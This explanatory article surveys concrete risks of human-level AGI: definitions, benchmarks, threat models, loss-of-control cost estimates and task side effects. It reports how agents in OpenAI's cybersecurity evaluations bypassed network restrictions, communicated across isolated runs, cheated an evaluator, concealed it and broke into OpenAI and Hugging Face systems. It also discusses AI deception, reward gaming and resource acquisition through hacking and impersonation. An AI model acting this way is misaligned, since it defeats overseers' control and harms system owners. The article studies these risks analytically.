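# Concrete risks of human-level AGI: side effects, resource acquisition, mass deployment and economic disruption

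## What a typical human-level AGI is, and what is left out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual work people do, whereas a chess program or a route planner handles one kind. A human-level AGI can do roughly any intellectual task that a skilled person could do working remotely at a computer, and about as well. Much of the older writing on the dangers of AGI concerns machines far above this level, and the harm it describes often comes through inventions that may never exist. The concrete risks of a human-level system are a narrower subject, which covers what can go wrong when a company gives the system an ordinary job. The system might damage things nobody told it to protect, or gather money and access nobody meant it to have. It might also put many people out of work, serve someone who wants to do harm, or end up making decisions that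 people can no longer take back.

### Three definitions

The remote-worker standard comes from Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagined a system with no body that can do anything a human working remotely from a computer could do. It could fill any job a firm could give to someone it only meets online, including the dull parts, such as chasing a late reply or noticing that a spreadsheet is out of date. The standard is fairly high, because Karnofsky thought each system might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders.

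*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against the mind of a well-educated adult. It adapts human tests for machines, starting from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test-score statistics. Ten broad abilities count for 10% each, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's abilities were very uneven. It scored ten out of ten in mathematics and in reading and writing, nine in general knowledge and seven in reasoning about new problems, but four in working memory, three in speed and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what it has recently learned.

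An ordinary average may be the wrong way to combine the scores in such a profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that in people an extreme deficit in one ability typically impairs the whole, and it compares models under different averaging rules. The ordinary mean of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but their geometric mean (multiply the ten together, then take the tenth root) is zero because one of the scores is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also reads the standard strictly, requiring parity across the full profile, so the systems in the 2025 study fail however well they do on their strongest abilities.

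A system can meet the mind standard but not the job standard, or the reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI. They leave out specialised know-how and do not offer the score as a predictor of automation. A system with a perfect score would still have to learn the trade, like a bright graduate starting in a new industry. Conversely, a system might do a great deal of paid remote work but fail the tests of musical rhythm. Neither standard covers physical skill.

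A third definition goes well beyond the human level, although Ricón meant it to keep science fiction out. In Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), José Luis Ricón defines an AGI as an agent that has a vastly more accurate model of the world than a human does in the areas that matter for competing over resources, and that makes predictions at a similar rate or faster. As a practical approximation, he suggests imagining a system that can do any cognitive task any living person can do, but 100 times faster and with better planning. The AGI need not be fully general, and might be unable to compose poetry or fold clothes. Conclusions about Ricón's system do not automatically apply to a remote worker of ordinary foresight, and arguments that rely on the extra speed or planning are weaker when applied to a human-level system.

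The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that "general intelligence" is meaningless because a strategy is only clever relative to a goal and an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. On Nintil, Ricón replies using Pinker's own alternative definition of intelligence, the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, one system is more general than another if it can attain more of the goals someone might give it. For example, a person can turn a written description of a program into working code, while a monkey cannot. Ricón concedes that specialised systems will keep beating general ones at their own tasks, as AlphaFold beats people at predicting protein structures, but a general system can recognise when to use such a tool.

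### A steel mill run for profit

In the *AI views and disagreements AMA*, a public question session in March 2022, a reader argued that a typical AGI would most likely have a "mundane, neutral-to-benevolent goal", such as maximising profit by running a steel factory and selling steel. The session followed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of debates among specialists that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, hosted. The reader had asked whether AGI was a greater threat to human existence than engineered pandemics, and Nate Soares of MIRI had answered that it was, and that disaster was the default. The reader replied that few well-resourced groups want a bioweapon, but all kinds of companies, states and charities will want an AGI, and that a cautious government would insist on very good alignment before putting one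 in charge of its armed forces.

Suppose the mill's owner instructs a human-level AGI to maximise the mill's profit. The system buys the scrap, alloys and electricity, and schedules the furnaces and maintenance shutdowns. It quotes prices, signs sales contracts and spends from a budget in the company's bank account. It hires contractors, from hauliers to lawyers, by email and telephone. It cannot do physical work, so people operate the furnaces and cranes to its schedule. The owner and a plant manager read its reports and can, in principle, switch it off. A human general manager might have the same powers.

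This makes the system an agent: it takes a series of actions towards a goal, observes the results and adjusts, with little human intervention. Nintil contrasts agents with oracles, which answer a question and then do nothing further. An oracle would give the mill a plan for buying scrap more cheaply, while the mill's agent places the order, sees that the lorry is late and orders from someone else. Ricón focuses on agents because they are more dangerous, and thinks developers could turn an oracle into one without much difficulty. Each running instance of the trained model is a copy. The mill might use one copy for everything, or one for purchasing and another for sales.

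The goal a system pursues may not be the one its owner gave it. Developers train a modern AI model by running it on many tasks, scoring the results and adjusting its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, rather than by writing a goal into it. This selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Systems pursuing the mill's long-run earnings, the profit figure in the monthly report or the owner's approval might all score equally well. They would behave differently when, say, delaying a furnace repair would make this quarter's accounts look better. A commenter in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* suggested that, at the extreme, "maximize profit" might amount to raising a number in one place in a computer's memory, which does not require customers.

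Misalignment is the gap between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. People disagree about how wide the gap would be. The reader who proposed the steel factory assumed that the system would more or less pursue what it was instructed to. Soares, in the *AI views and disagreements AMA*, assumed that it would end up optimising for something close to arbitrary.

### Powers set aside and advantages that remain

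Many accounts of catastrophe assume that an AI has one of three powers, and Nintil excludes all three to see how much risk is left. The first is advanced nanotechnology, often a self-replicating kind that an AI develops almost overnight. In a scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky's that Ricón quotes, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, talks someone into mixing the resulting proteins, and obtains a microscopic factory. The second is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, until the result is far beyond human understanding. The third is superhuman manipulation, the power to convince anyone of anything.

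Ricón's system has a weaker version of each of these abilities. It can design weapons that a present-day engineer would recognise. It can improve somewhat and run on more hardware, but it starts close to its peak ability. It can deceive people about as well as the most skilled human con artist. Karnofsky likewise argues in Cold Takes that the danger does not depend on "cognitive superpowers", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for abilities vastly beyond human ones. However, Karnofsky allows for a feedback loop that Ricón mostly rules out. His systems research how to use computing power more efficiently, so more of them can run on the same machines and do more research. This increases their number, but not necessarily the ability of any one of them.

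Leaving out these three powers is an assumption of the argument, not a prediction that they will never exist. Ricón says explicitly that being science fiction doesn't make something impossible, and that many common inventions were once science fiction. If any of the three did arrive, the risks would be larger than in the human-level case.

Even without them, a system no cleverer than a skilled employee differs from one in several ways that matter at the mill.

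- **Copying.** A mill that wants a second good purchasing manager has to find and train one. A second copy of a model needs only hardware, and Cold Takes notes that the computers a developer uses for training can afterwards run a great many copies at once.
- **Speed.** By the estimate in Nintil, GPT-3, a model of 2020, could write a 300-word paragraph in about ten seconds. The advantage is patchy. Hendrycks and colleagues include reaction time and moving a pointer in their speed tests, and GPT-5 took only three points out of ten there. Furnaces and lorries do not go any faster either.
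- **Memory.** Ricón supposes a system that starts with all public data and forgets nothing it acquires later. GPT-5's zero for memory storage sits awkwardly with that. The two claims concern different things, though. A system can search every invoice the mill has ever received and still fail to learn, after three bad deliveries, to distrust a supplier.
- **Work without rest.** Software on a server needs no sleep or holidays, so the mill's system can watch electricity prices at three in the morning as closely as at noon.

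Ricón also lists superior strategic planning, but only for his stronger system, so a human-level AGI would not have that advantage. He observes that all these advantages depend on the surroundings. An AGI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London could do little more. Such a system has more opportunities in the modern world, because anyone can rent computers fairly anonymously and people conduct so many of their dealings through a screen.

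### How close the systems of late 2026 come

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests the remote-worker standard fairly directly. It consists of 240 projects from professional freelancers, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work each. An agent passes a project if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. In July 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 16.1% of projects. The best agent eight months earlier had passed 2.5%. Some failures were hard to spot. On an architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an appealing picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed.

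The 16% could be too low or too high for a job like the mill manager's. The index includes a lot of 3D design, video and audio work, which requires graphical software that agents are weak at operating, so the figure may be too low for office work. But Scale Labs excluded projects that need direct contact with clients or long-term evaluation, and the mill's manager spends much of the day haggling with suppliers and making choices whose benefits appear months later.

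A newer test gives a higher score. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested AI models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge a colleague's. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points on the marking scheme. The freelance index gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough, so its 16% and Epoch's 65% could both describe a worker who gets much of a job right but seldom hands in something a client would accept.

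The latest score that Hendrycks and colleagues published for a model measured against a well-educated adult is GPT-5's 57%, and models have improved a great deal since. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the aim of an unfamiliar game without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% when the testing software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The difference suggests that difficulty retaining earlier work still limits such systems, which is consistent with the memory gap that Hendrycks and colleagues found in older models.

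None of these tests measures whether a system meets Ricón's definition, which requires a vastly more accurate picture of the world. The limited evidence suggests greater speed but not superior planning. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Astra did only things he could do on his own, but faster.

The unevenness became more striking in the last weeks of 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. Days later, in the weekly newsletter *AI #196*, TheZvi treated the proof as established but called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. In early December, TheZvi wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but a step backwards in many forms of usefulness. These are one heavy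 user's impressions, but an employer hiring a mill manager would care more about such weaknesses than about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

After Astra's release in September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry's claims, responded to Huang by citing ten tasks he and Miles Brundage had proposed, of which a system should complete at least eight.

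The disagreement is partly about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, so in his view AGI came years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly general system would not need to read the entire internet first. On 22 November Elon Musk went further and announced that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports AI researcher Yann LeCun's objection that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun's objection weakens Musk's claim, but it matters less under a remote-worker standard, which requires no physical skill.

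Whether a system counts as AGI also matters less to the risks than the debate over the label suggests. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a system with strong abilities in biology or hacking could help cause a disaster while being mediocre at everything else, though it holds that loss of control does depend on AGI. In Nintil, Ricón sets a lower bar even for loss of control, and considers a system dangerous once it can plan and remember well enough to compete for resources, whatever else it cannot do.

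## From thought experiments to threat models

The best-known thought experiment about dangerous AI concerns a machine that makes paperclips. In Nick Bostrom's 2003 version, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It has a use for people's metal and a reason to stop them from switching it off, but it bears them no ill will. A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, retells the story with a machine that consumes all the metal on the planet.

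### What the paperclip maximiser can and cannot show

The paperclip story supports two claims. The first is that intelligence does not determine goals. A machine could plan brilliantly and still pursue something pointless, so nobody can rely on an intelligent system to realise that making paperclips is not worthwhile. The second is that a harmless-sounding goal can lead to harmful instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. Money, access and continued operation help with almost any goal, so the story would work equally well with steel instead of paperclips.

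Both claims are about what is possible. The story leaves out who would build such a machine, how training would give it one fixed goal, and how it became strong enough to defeat everyone who objected. Without these steps, a reader cannot tell whether the chance of disaster is one in two or one in a million. The story also transfers poorly to the steel mill, because profit, unlike a count of paperclips, depends on paying customers. A system with the abilities of a skilled manager would still have to borrow, negotiate and apply for permits.

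Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raises a further objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that the traditional case assumes a model that pursues a single narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas his company's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from human writing. He thinks people who do not build AI systems underestimate how often tidy accounts of the systems' behaviour turn out to be wrong. He still considers misalignment a real danger, because training produces many strange behaviours, and some of them could be persistent, coherent and destructive even if none resembles an obsession with making paperclips.

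### Development models and risk models

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a broader complaint in 2019, which Nintil quotes. He said that most of the writing on catastrophic AI accidents consisted of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and that hardly any sceptic had answered it point by point. Much of it also predated deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Garfinkel found it hard to connect its toy scenarios to anything that seemed plausible, partly because they often relied on a massive jump in a single system's abilities. He granted that thought experiments have some force and warned that he was not a technical researcher, but he thought it significant that many AI researchers heard a summary of the argument and remained unpersuaded.

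In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher speaking for himself, divides a threat model into two parts. A development model explains how people come to build an AGI, and a risk model explains how that AGI leads to catastrophe. The two models must describe the same kind of system.

By this standard, the paperclip maximiser has a risk model, in which plans lead to power, survival and resources, but no development model. Engineers can think of remedies, such as a system that optimises less strongly, without knowing whether anyone will ever build a paperclip maximiser. Neural networks had the opposite problem when Shah gave his talk. People knew how to train them on games or text, but did not agree on how the result would become dangerous, so they had no clear idea of what to fix.

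Shah's own proposal was "bad generalization". Developers train a neural network on many different tasks until it acquires general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as the start of a pandemic, and the system reasons its way to a new course of action. It is still highly effective but no longer does what people want. The mill's system might have learned its job in years when scrap was plentiful. If an embargo cut off the supply, it could keep the furnaces running in a way the owner would never have approved, because its training had never separated what the owner wanted from what had always worked. Shah said that the field still lacked compelling examples.

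*My AGI Threat Model* responds directly to Shah and Garfinkel. It describes an agent with a learned model of the world, a planner, and a learned sense of which outcomes are good, all of which keep changing as rewards come in. The danger is that many different values fit the same history of rewards. For example, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying produce the same rewards until the system tells a lie that nobody notices. The essay also predicts that some people will experiment with rewards as crude as a rising bank balance, which is roughly what the mill's owner asks for.

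The essay's model of how AI develops has held up less well than its model of the risks. It assumes by default that the system starts from nothing and keeps learning throughout its working life. The leading systems of 2026 began by learning to predict human text, and GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories suggests that learning during use was still a weak point in 2025. But the ambiguity between learning not to lie and learning not to get caught arises whenever people reward behaviour they can only partly observe, regardless of how the agent starts out.

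The *Threat Model Literature Review* of 2022 sorts threat models by their technical cause and path to disaster, and lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. The causes include specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a flawed measure of what people want, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. The review favours threat models that state their assumptions, which lets readers who reject a conclusion say which assumption is wrong. In her scenario, for example, Ajeya Cotra assumes that companies race each other, that training on human feedback keeps producing more capable models, and that companies take only basic safety measures.

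The review also contains a later threat model of Shah's, with a more explicit development model. It imagines training as a very simple search:

1. Start with a neural network whose internal numbers are random.
2. Make a small random change to the numbers.
3. Keep the change if the network now does better at the training task.
4. Repeat an enormous number of times.

Real training is far more efficient, but Shah claims it is similar in the ways that matter for safety. If the task is hard enough, the search should find programs that roughly imitate a planner, which considers possible actions, predicts their consequences, scores them by some internal measure and chooses the best. This measure may differ from the one the developers used in step 3. At the mill, developers might reward good long-term management and get a planner that scores its options by next month's accounts. Shah is most uncertain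 about how closely a real network, with limited computing power, would resemble this planner, and whether an approximate planner would be dangerous in the same way.

### Ricón's method

Ricón's essay on Nintil divides the standard argument into three claims: people will build AGI, its goals will conflict with ours, and it will win the conflict. He found plenty of writing on the first two claims but little on the third. Writers tended to assert that the AGI would win, citing nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement or superhuman manipulation.

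He removes all three, along with anything else a sceptic would call science fiction, and asks what speed, memory and planning can do by themselves. He says an argument should use no more premises than necessary, and he recommends starting with the restricted case when addressing a wider audience.

Ricón uses the method to examine what a hostile AGI could do, not why an AGI would turn against people. He gives his system the goal of making Earth inhospitable to life, and supposes that nobody took any precautions before switching it on. He does this to separate the question of who would win from the question of how goals go wrong, and says explicitly that he is not arguing that arbitrary goals are dangerous. If his scenarios are convincing, they show that a hostile system of this kind would be a serious opponent. The owner of a steel mill would still need some other reason, such as Shah's, to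 think that the mill's system might become hostile, whereas a terrorist could deliberately give a system a destructive goal.

Some of Ricón's exclusions have held up better than others since 2022. He limited his system to the persuasive powers of the most skilled human con artist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, all of them at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions they could argue best, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and earned bonuses for their conversations. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group, and AI beat them by a further 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

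So in written argument about policy, AI already exceeds a very demanding human benchmark. This does not quite exceed Ricón's limit, because the comparison was with debaters rather than con artists, and changing someone's view of a policy is easier than getting them to hand over a password. The combined effect was about 13 points, which is also a long way from being able to convince anyone of anything. But it is no longer safe to assume that the persuasive abilities of a human-level AGI would stop at the level of the best people.

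The case for excluding recursive self-improvement is also weaker than it was, since Amodei reports that AI already speeds up the development of its successors at Anthropic. But Ricón expected AGI to come from language models with some reinforcement learning added, which describes the leading systems of 2026 fairly well.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei takes almost the opposite approach. He asks the reader to suppose that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027, all of them far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman and able to think ten times as fast as we do. He lists five things that would worry a national security adviser. The country might have hostile intentions of its own. It might help terrorists by following their orders. A dictator or a company might control it and use it to seize power. It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or an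 extreme concentration of wealth. Finally, the pace of change might destabilise other societies.

The analogy makes the problem familiar, because governments already assess foreign powers without knowing exactly what they will do. It also shows that misalignment is only one of the dangers, since the adviser would still have four worries even if the country were perfectly obedient.

But the analogy has no development model, and it starts well above the human level. Fifty million AIs as capable as a competent purchasing manager would disrupt the world's labour markets without necessarily inventing a new weapon. Amodei points out that the comparison is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. Families, factions and the need for food also limit what a real country's government can do, and the adviser could not count on any of these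 limits in a data centre.

### Putting a price on loss of control

Another way to make scenarios comparable is to estimate their cost. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, did this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that explained how the harm came about and fitted at least one of four policy definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome precisely enough for a cost estimate.

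In one of the 12 scenarios, from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, a web of automated production becomes so hard to stop that even in the best case, shutting it down causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. To estimate the cost, Stix and colleagues compare it with the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932. World GDP in 2025 was $111.3 trillion, and 15% of that is about $16.7 trillion. They rightly call this figure extremely conservative, because it covers only one year's loss at that rate. Ten such years would cost $167 trillion before discounting.

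The estimated cost of human extinction, $543.5 trillion, is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and an older estimate of $600 trillion by the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued a life at $50,000. By this measure, a severe enough decade-long economic depression would cost nearly a third as much as everyone dying, which suggests that dollars are a poor measure of the largest harms.

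The estimates are more useful for separating minor failures from serious ones. Stix and colleagues call a failure a "deviation" if it is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapt from a US government assessment of national risks. If the mill's system bought a million dollars' worth of the wrong alloy, that would be a deviation. "Bounded" loss of control is more damaging and harder to contain, but people can eventually stop it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

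The graph that accompanies these categories plots severity against persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, so it contains less information than it appears to. The selection of scenarios is also skewed towards outcomes whose costs are easy to estimate. They acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to estimate, and they leave out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is too uncertain. This omission is no reason to think gradual disempowerment unlikely or unimportant.

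### The UN panel's definition

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body appointed by the UN General Assembly, published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. People lose control of an autonomous AI system, as the panel defines it, when they can no longer reliably steer, restrict or shut it down. This definition does not mention superintelligence or extinction, and an ordinary manager could apply it. If the mill's system kept buying on credit after the owner told it to stop, and nobody could lock it out of the bank account, the owner would have lost control of it.

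The panel examined a real case. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said three conditions had coincided: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Ricón had assumed the goal in order to study the capability, but in this case both appeared together.

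The UN panel does not treat this as an ordinary malfunction, for reasons given in a passage of its brief that Common Dreams reproduced in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system that makes random mistakes generally improves as it becomes more competent, but a capable system whose actions consistently serve the wrong goal can get worse, because better planning helps it reach that goal. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and says only that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

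Others disagree about how much the case shows. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, goes further than the panel and argues that the breach followed much of the path of a takeover attempt, though without the ambition to take over. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu in *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that the science-fiction scenario of AI rapidly outgrowing human control did not seem to have happened, and that companies such as OpenAI have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. His first point is compatible with the panel's findings, because the panel's definition does not require that scenario. Exaggeration is a fair concern about OpenAI's descriptions, but Hugging Face published its own account, and the panel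 also drew on an independent investigation.

The drawback of a practical definition is its breadth. Stix and colleagues had already criticised similar wording in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, noting that a literal reading would include an agent that cheats on a test. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. A threshold low enough to produce a daily count is useful for spotting trends, but the count is a poor guide to severity unless someone also sorts the incidents by the harm they did, as Stix and colleagues do with scenarios.

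### Detail and probability

One objection to the emphasis on concrete scenarios is that added detail can make an event seem more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In one of their experiments, some professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Others estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave a higher probability, although its scenario could not be more probable, because the invasion made the break easier to imagine.

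People can make the same mistake with AI scenarios. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A vivid account of how the mill's system deceives its manager, borrows money, rents computers and so on may feel much more probable than that.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* splits the argument into six claims and multiplies their probabilities to get about 5%. As the *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises it, the claims run from whether people can affordably build the relevant systems by 2070 (65%) to whether the outcome would be an existential catastrophe. The total is equivalent to six claims at roughly 61% each. Adding ten percentage points to each would raise it to about 12%, so modest disagreements about individual steps can more than double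 the estimate.

There are two good replies to the objection. One, which the review raises against Carlsmith, is that multiplying probabilities can also make a risk look too small, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps each have a true probability of 99%, the whole chain has a probability of about 90%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 90% will get about 35%.

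The other reply is that a scenario is one route among many. If there were five independent stories, each with a 17% chance, the chance of at least one coming true would be about 60%. That figure is only illustrative, because real scenarios are not independent. Most require the same capable and misaligned system. But refuting one story about the mill does not refute the others. Amodei relies on this point when he says that nobody needs a specific narrow story to be worried by a combination of intelligence, agency and poor controllability.

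The objection does affect how one should use Ricón's method. An argument for disaster is stronger if it doesn't need nanotechnology, because it has one premise fewer, but a prediction that disaster will come in a world without nanotechnology is less likely to be true than a prediction of disaster by any route, because it adds a condition. It is therefore best to use Ricón's scenarios to test whether a mechanism could work, and to assign probabilities to the broader class of events they illustrate.

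### Whether a restricted picture understates the danger

Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to the steel mill example for a different reason. He asked the reader who had proposed it whether they were assuming that early AGI would not be much smarter than a human. He expected AGI to far exceed human intelligence, and an early research system to destroy the world, long before anyone used AGI commercially. He called this a minor objection. His main objection was that nobody knew how to make a system reliably pursue a goal such as the mill's profit, and anyone who could would already have solved most of the problem.

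Events up to late 2026 support only part of this. Bensinger's timetable left little room for a long period in which companies sold useful but uneven systems, yet they now sell agents that do a meaningful share of skilled remote work. He could answer that none of these agents is yet the AGI he had in mind. On the other hand, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, which fits his expectation that serious trouble would start in research. An account that begins with the mill could leave out hazards that appear before a system is deployed.

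Yudkowsky's idea of Vingean uncertainty raises a deeper difficulty. Someone playing Go against AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, we might be fairly sure that a very intelligent system will reach its goal but have little idea how. A stronger version of the idea holds that we could not even conceive of some of the system's methods, just as a person in the tenth century listing ways to cool a room would not have thought of air conditioning. If so, listing concrete scenarios and blocking them one by one would give false comfort.

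On Nintil, Ricón replies that the tenth-century person did not know the relevant physics, whereas we know roughly the laws of physics and something about how societies work. He argues that we should therefore be able to anticipate the general outline of an AGI's plan, even if the details might surprise us. An AGI would try to acquire resources and protect itself, and since it starts out with only an internet connection, it would probably begin by hacking, bribing and impersonating people. Ricón still thinks it sensible to expect surprises, but he does not think this makes it pointless to look for scenarios and remedies.

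His reply is more persuasive for a human-level system than for a superintelligence. By definition, a system about as capable as a skilled person can't use methods that no skilled person could think of, though many fast copies might find a weakness before its defenders do. The Hugging Face breach fits this pattern. The exact chain of actions surprised OpenAI, but a security engineer could have foreseen that agents might look for a way onto the internet and for the answers to their test. Yudkowsky's point still holds for systems far above the human level, and a list of foreseeable risks is only a minimum.

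### How the public responds

Ricón's case for leaving out science fiction is partly a claim about audiences. Some critics worry that dramatic warnings distract audiences from problems that AI already causes, such as bias. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasised its immediate effects on society, or described its potential benefits. They then asked how concerned people were about different kinds of harm.

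The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their much greater concern. This is good evidence that warnings about extinction don't displace other concerns, at least over the course of a survey. It doesn't show what months of news coverage would do, or whether politicians with limited time behave like survey respondents. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't compare a story about nanotechnology with one about a steel mill, so their results don't show whether Ricón's restricted case persuades more people. But the greater concern about immediate harms suggests that an account starting with ordinary jobs and familiar failures would at least begin with what already worries most people.

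## Unintended side effects of doing a task

The mill's system can cause harm by doing its job well. A side effect is a change that the task did not call for and that the person who set the task would not want. Suppose the owner asks for a smaller electricity bill, and the system moves the noisiest melting to three in the morning, when power is cheap. The bill falls, but the noise keeps people in the next village awake.

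### Telling side effects from other failures

An error differs from a side effect because the system does the task itself badly. For example, it might misread a decimal point and order 200 tonnes of manganese instead of 20. More competent systems should make fewer such errors, but they won't necessarily cause fewer side effects, since a better scheduler may find even more ways to use cheap electricity at night.

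A proxy goal is a measurable target that stands in for what people want, and a system can meet it without giving them what they want. If the owner judges customer service by the number of complaints, the system could remove the complaints address from the website. Complaints would fall, but the customers would be as unhappy as before, so the owner would not get what he wanted. In the electricity case, the owner did get what he wanted, but the villagers were harmed.

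In deliberate misuse, someone wants the AGI to carry out the harmful act. For example, a plant manager might tell it to forge strength certificates for a batch of weak steel, and it might obey.

These boundaries are not sharp. One could say that the owner really wanted a lower bill without upsetting the village, which would make the bill a proxy too. The two problems are still worth separating because they need different remedies. A better measure of customer satisfaction would fix the complaints problem, but measuring the mill's electricity bill better would not help the villagers.

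### What the objective leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard account of the problem and argues that researchers can study accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. In one example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such thing in advance.

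The reasoning applies to any objective that covers only part of the world. Call the mill's profit P, and let y be everything it leaves out, such as the villagers' sleep and the temperature of the river. Because y is not part of the objective, changing it does not lower the system's score. If pumping hot cooling water into the river raises P by one euro, a system that maximises P will do it, however many fish die. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

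An unplanned change can be harmless, for example if the mill's waste heat warmed the village greenhouses. The paper describes side effects as a stand-in for the real concern, harm to others. It still expects side effects to be harmful on average because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a change that ignores their wishes is more likely to spoil something than improve it.

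Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as agents worked in more complex environments with less supervision. They gave machines controlling industrial processes as a case where people might be unable to correct the harm. More careful design can only partly prevent this. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) that any practical model of a complex environment will be incomplete, whether a person writes it or a machine learns it.

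### Penalising change

If nobody can list all the vases, an obvious alternative is to penalise change in general. The agent then maximises

score = R − λ × d

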